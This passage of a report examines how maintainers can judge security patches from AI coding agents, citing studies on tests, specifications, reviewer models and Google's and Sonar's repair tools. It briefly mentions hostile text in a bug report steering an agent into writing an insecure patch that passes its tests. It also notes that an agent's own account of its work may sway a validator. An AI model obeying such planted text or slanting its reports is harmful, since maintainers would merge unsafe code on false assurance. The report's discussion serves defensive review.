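Roychoudhury and colleagues ask why people trust code from human programmers more than code from language models, when both contain bugs. Part of their answer is that a human author can take the blame and answer questions later, at least until they leave the organisation. Reviewers also know the author's reputation. An agent has to earn trust in other ways, and the researchers describe four, each of which has a weakness:

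| Evidence | What the agent or its software does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | Writes inputs and expected results from the request, then runs them against the patch. | The tests cover few inputs and may repeat the agent's misreading. |
| Inferred specifications | Works out what each function should do, and uses this to justify the patch and check the tests. | The specification may be wrong or leave something out. |
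| Formal proofs | Writes code together with a proof that a separate tool checks. | The proof may be about the wrong behaviour. |
| Guardrails | Filter hostile input before the model reads it, and scan the code it writes. | They stop only what they recognise. |

The researchers present tests as giving an initial degree of trust and proofs as giving more. Proofs deserve that extra trust only if the specification is correct, and many of the specifications Opus wrote for *SWE-Proof* were not. Guardrails shouldn't be ranked with tests and proofs, because they protect the agent from attack and do little to show that a patch is correct. They are still necessary, since hostile text in a bug report can lead an agent to write an insecure patch that passes every test.

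### Recording what the evidence covers

"All tests pass" leaves out most of what a maintainer needs to know. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, propose recording five things whenever someone judges a patch:

| Dimension | What to record | Why a maintainer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where each test came from, and what the agent saw of it | A test that guided the agent's edits is not independent evidence. |
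| Behavioural scope | Which inputs, properties and components the checks cover | The patch may be wrong everywhere else. |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results came from | The patch and the test may share a mistake. |
| Execution integrity | Software versions, skipped tests, errors and timeouts | A test that never ran can look like one that passed. |
| Label adjudication | Who decided that the patch was correct, by what rule, and who disagreed | The verdict may be a matter of opinion. |

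The five entries don't add up to a score, because strong evidence on one doesn't make up for a weakness on another. Under the exposure rule, a test counts as independent only if its code and results both stay hidden until the agent has finished. Even an agent that never sees the code can use repeated pass or fail results to choose its next edit.

Wu and colleagues applied the framework to 33 earlier studies and audits. One of these examined 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' available tests exposed 68 wrong patches. Comparing the patches' behaviour with that of the developers' fixes flagged 260, including 215 that the tests had missed. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, however. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

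Human verdicts are uncertain too. In another study, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Test results can also be wrong. One group of researchers corrected the software that read the test logs for SWE-bench Verified, and this alone changed the outcome for 79 patches.

Many of these audits relied on the developers' fix, which a maintainer with a new bug doesn't have. Wu and colleagues list four possible substitutes: explicit contracts, tests based on the requirements, properties that the patch must preserve, and the maintainer's review. They haven't yet tested whether their framework improves decisions, or whether two people would complete it the same way.

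### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose that a share p of an agent's patches are correct. A check accepts a share t of the correct patches and a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

share correct among accepted patches = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then 60 of 100 patches are correct. The check accepts 54 of those and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 62 accepted patches, or 87%, are correct. It also rejects six correct patches.

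The result depends heavily on p, the share of the agent's patches that are correct. If only 10 of the 100 patches had been correct, the same check would accept 9 correct patches and 18 wrong ones, so only a third of the accepted patches would be correct. A claim that a check catches 80% of wrong patches is therefore hard to use without knowing p.

Now add a second check that, used alone, has the same t and f. How much it helps depends on what it does with the 8 wrong patches that got past the first:

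| Second check | Correct patches left | Wrong patches left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Its errors are unrelated to the first check's | 48.6 | 1.6 | 97% |
| It accepts 6 of the 8 | 48.6 | 6 | 89% |
| It accepts all 8 | 48.6 | 8 | 86% |

Those 8 wrong patches have already passed one check, and if both checks are based on the same misreading of the issue, most of the 8 will pass the second too. In the last row, the second check makes the results slightly worse because it rejects some correct patches and no wrong ones.

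### SpecRover's reviewer

SpecRover, the agent that summarises intent in prose, uses a reviewer to check both its patches and its tests. One agent writes a test that should reproduce the issue, and another writes the patch. The reviewer receives the issue, the test, the patch, and the results of running the test before and after the patch. Its prompt attributes the test and the patch to two different engineers and warns that either may be wrong. SpecRover accepts a patch only if the reviewer approves both the patch and the test, and otherwise sends the reviewer's explanation back for another attempt.

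Ruan and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with the actual outcomes on 119 issues from SWE-bench Lite:

| Reviewer's decision | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 26 | 26 |
| Rejected | 16 | 51 |

Here p is 42 / 119, or 35%, t is 62% and f is 34%. The reviewer raised the share of correct patches from 35% to 50%, but rejected 16 of the 42 correct ones. "Correct" in this table seems to mean that a patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the researchers read all 93 SpecRover patches that passed those tests, they found only 56 equivalent to the developers' fixes, so the true share may be lower than 50%. The reviewer ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current model would probably do better.

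### Google's abstain-and-validate policy

An agent can also save reviewers' time by declining to attempt a bug. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, describe how Google combines this with a check on the finished patch:

1. Before the agent starts, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug report and estimates whether the agent will succeed. It looks for a clear problem, a precise location, a small expected fix, a way to reproduce the bug, and a report that contains everything needed. If the estimate is below 0.5, the system abstains.
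2. After the agent writes a patch, the system builds the program and runs the tests most directly affected.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and the original versions of the files that the agent changed, and writes a specification of a good fix.
4. A second call to Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the patch with the specification and gives a verdict and a confidence score.

The researchers tried this on 174 bugs reported by Google's staff. The agent, also running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 20 attempts at each, and an attempt succeeded if it passed a test that the agent hadn't seen:

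| Policy | Bugs with a patch to show | Success rate of a single patch |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention, and a favourable verdict | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention, and confidence in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
| Abstention, and confidence in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

A reviewer would much rather read patches from the last row than the first, but the policy also discards many good ones. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts. Going by the reported rates, only about 17 of those bugs remained after abstention. When the researchers measured validation alone, the strictest setting accepted a correct patch only 16% of the time, averaged over bugs.

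The generated specification seems to have helped. With it, the validator rejected 58% of the wrong patches that had passed the build and tests, compared with 7% without it. But the validator without a specification also read the agent's full log instead of just the patch and test results. The agent's own account of its work may have influenced that validator's decisions, so the specification may not explain the whole difference.

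A generated specification can also repeat the agent's misreading of a bug report. One bug report asked for amounts of money to appear without a decimal point in a particular case. The developers changed only the relevant calls to the formatting function, while the agent removed the decimal point everywhere. The specification named the right function but also failed to limit the change to that case, and the validator accepted the patch with high confidence.

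The results for 50 bugs found by sanitizers are the most relevant to security. Each bug came with a test that reproduced the error, and half of the patches that passed this test were acceptable when people compared them with the developers' fixes. The strictest validation raised that share to 62% with a specification and 65% without one. A developer shown four unvalidated patches that passed the test had a 74% chance of seeing at least one that was right, but someone still had to identify it. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that patches that pass a real reproduction test are harder to tell apart, and that generating more executable tests might help.

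### How Sonar and Google use repair agents

Sonar, which makes the code analyser SonarQube, gives its agent a narrower task. Mirchev, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2026) describe how the agent works. SonarQube first reports problems in a proposed change. The agent groups problems that are close together in the code and writes patches for each group. SonarQube then analyses the code again to check whether the problems are gone and whether new ones have appeared. The agent then combines the patches and explains each edited fragment. Developers can accept individual suggestions or receive the fixes as a separate pull request, a proposed change they can inspect before merging.

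Rerunning the analyser is quick and repeatable, but it checks the fix with the same tool that found the problem, so a patch that hides a flaw from SonarQube's rules would pass. The project's own tests and the developer's review are therefore still needed.

Sonar's public statements are inconsistent about whether customers need to review the agent's fixes. The product page promises that nothing enters the codebase without the customer's sign-off, and Sonar's documentation page, *Remediation Agent*, tells users to review changes before merging them. But Sonar's *Close the loop with automated remediation* advertises that no manual review cycle is required. A customer who believed that claim could remove the only check that doesn't depend on Sonar's analyser or the project's existing tests.

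Google's CodeMender uses a wider range of checks. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists static analysis, which examines code without running it, along with dynamic analysis, fuzzing, SMT solvers and differential testing, which compares two versions of a program. A language model also compares the code before and after a patch to look for regressions. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

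CodeMender can also prevent vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. In the image library libwebp, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. Attackers used a 2023 buffer overflow in libwebp against iPhones, and according to Popa and Flynn, these annotations would have made it impossible to exploit. The checks enforce the bounds each time the program runs, so nobody has to predict which input will violate them.

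Since July 2026, Google has offered CodeMender to customers in preview. It builds an exploit in an isolated environment to confirm that a flaw is real, then writes and tests a patch. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) state in *Now in preview* that developers must approve each patch before it enters the repository. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that audit logs and identity management were still planned features. At launch, a customer might therefore have needed its own record of who approved each patch.

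CodeMender also writes patches for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) limits this to memory-safety bugs in C and C++. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests. Google's engineers then review it, but only during the beta phase. After that, the maintainers may be the first people to read a patch. Google's announcements don't give the share of patches its reviewers reject, the figure that would best show whether ending the review is safe.

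### Guidance for open-source maintainers

In his Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide, Wheeler tells developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. He compares AI systems to junior developers, who write straightforward code well but struggle with complex situations and local context. He considers AI systems especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few adjacent lines, once someone has told them what to fix, and weakest when a complex vulnerability needs a complete fix that breaks nothing else.

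The guide also reports an objection from Mierczuk and colleagues to reviewing an agent's patch for a complex flaw. To judge the patch confidently, a reviewer may need to understand the code well enough to have written the fix, in which case the agent has saved little work. A machine-checkable property would help only if it were easier to review than the patch.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) similarly advises people who report flaws to supply a working proof of concept, test that any suggested fix resolves the problem, and review everything before sending it. It also warns that maintainers may write a different fix because they know the code better.

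### Seven conditions for merging

The research and the practice above support seven conditions, although no single source proposes them all. For the program that overflows when someone signs up with a name longer than 15 characters, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the maintainer would want to see |
|---|---|
| A property traceable to evidence | "The program rejects any name longer than 15 characters", with a link to the developer's answer that settled this |
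| A check independent of the patch's author | Attacks on the sign-up form that the agent never saw |
| Failure before the fix and success after it | A 20-character name that overflows the buffer in the old program and produces an error in the new one |
| Preserved behaviour | The same results from both versions for names of up to 15 characters |
| Stated assumptions | Each character takes up one byte, and no other code writes to the buffer |
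| A named person responsible | A maintainer of the sign-up code who approves the merge |
| A way to reverse the change | A separate commit that doesn't alter stored data |

A traceable property lets a reviewer see why the agent thinks the behaviour is right. The evidence for requiring one is mixed. BRIEF's plans and Google's generated specifications improved results, but Google's specifications did slightly worse than no specification on sanitizer bugs, and Opus gained nothing from writing its own.

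The arithmetic of filtering is the best argument for an independent check, but it is harder to say what counts as independent. Wu and colleagues point out that two models with different names may share training data and interpretations. Running the code can add some independence even when one model both writes and checks the fix, as in P2Patch, but the expected result must still come from a source other than the agent's reading of the issue.

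The least disputed condition for accepting a fix is that a check fails before the fix and passes after it. This would exclude the many passing checks that Xu and Wu found uninformative. But it is only a minimum, and it doesn't fit preventive changes. CodeMender's annotations in libwebp, for example, don't need a failing input to be worth merging. For such changes, a maintainer could instead ask which operations the new protection covers.

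Checking for preserved behaviour catches regressions that tests miss, but sometimes a correct fix has to change existing behaviour. Ruan and colleagues describe a patch that must change how other code calls a function, which makes old tests fail. SpecRover therefore has a final step that can recover a patch the regression tests rejected. A workable condition would allow differences in behaviour if someone explains and approves each one.

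Stated assumptions show a reviewer where a proof or test could fail. In the username example, 15 characters might not fit in 15 bytes, because many accented letters take two bytes in a common text encoding. A reviewer who sees the assumption can catch this. But an agent can list only the assumptions it has noticed, and most of the faulty specifications in *SWE-Proof* failed because they left something out.

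Naming the person who approves a fix gives others someone to question and makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked it. Mierczuk and colleagues want that person to be a skilled engineer who knows the codebase. But a named approver may still not review the fix carefully, and surveys suggest that many developers approve agents' actions out of habit. Naming an approver will work better if that person has few patches to read and a specific question to answer about each.

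Separate commits and pull requests make a code change easy to undo, but its effects are harder to reverse. If a patch shortens stored usernames, restoring the old code won't restore the names. Undoing a security patch also reopens the vulnerability, which attackers may have studied through the public fix. Being able to revert a patch therefore helps mainly when the patch breaks a feature, and much less when it fails to stop an attack.

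### Low-risk and high-risk code

Meeting all seven conditions for every patch would cost too much. Let q be the probability that a patch is correct after all the checks. Compared with leaving the bug to a programmer, merging a correct patch gains B, and merging a wrong one costs C. Merging is worthwhile if:

q / (1 − q) > C / B

With the 87% from the first filtering example, the left side is 54 / 8, or 6.75, so merging is worthwhile if a wrong merge does up to 6.75 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong merge in login code does 100 times as much harm as a correct one does good, q has to exceed 99%, and even the fully independent second check, at 97%, would fall short. Nobody can measure the harm and benefit exactly, but the formula shows why one acceptance rate can't suit all code.

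Automatic checks and a brief review may be enough for low-risk changes, which are small, easy to undo and far from anything an attacker can reach. *Beyond finding issues* (Sarkar, 2026) describes Sonar's agent as a tool for well-defined problems such as hardcoded secrets and null pointers. However, a small patch isn't necessarily low-risk. If an agent removes a password from the source code, SonarQube may stop reporting it, but anyone who copied the old code still has the password, so the fix is incomplete until somebody changes the password.

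The stricter treatment is warranted for fixes to code that handles untrusted input, checks identity or permissions, manages memory or encrypts data, and for fixes that span several components, where agents do worst. For these fixes, a maintainer should want all seven conditions met, with a check that covers every path if feasible and a reviewer who understands the code. On current evidence, a language model's approval should not replace that reviewer.

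If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, merging a narrow patch that blocks the known attack may be better than waiting for a complete fix. Maintainers can use the patch as a stopgap as long as they keep the bug report open until someone has fixed the cause.
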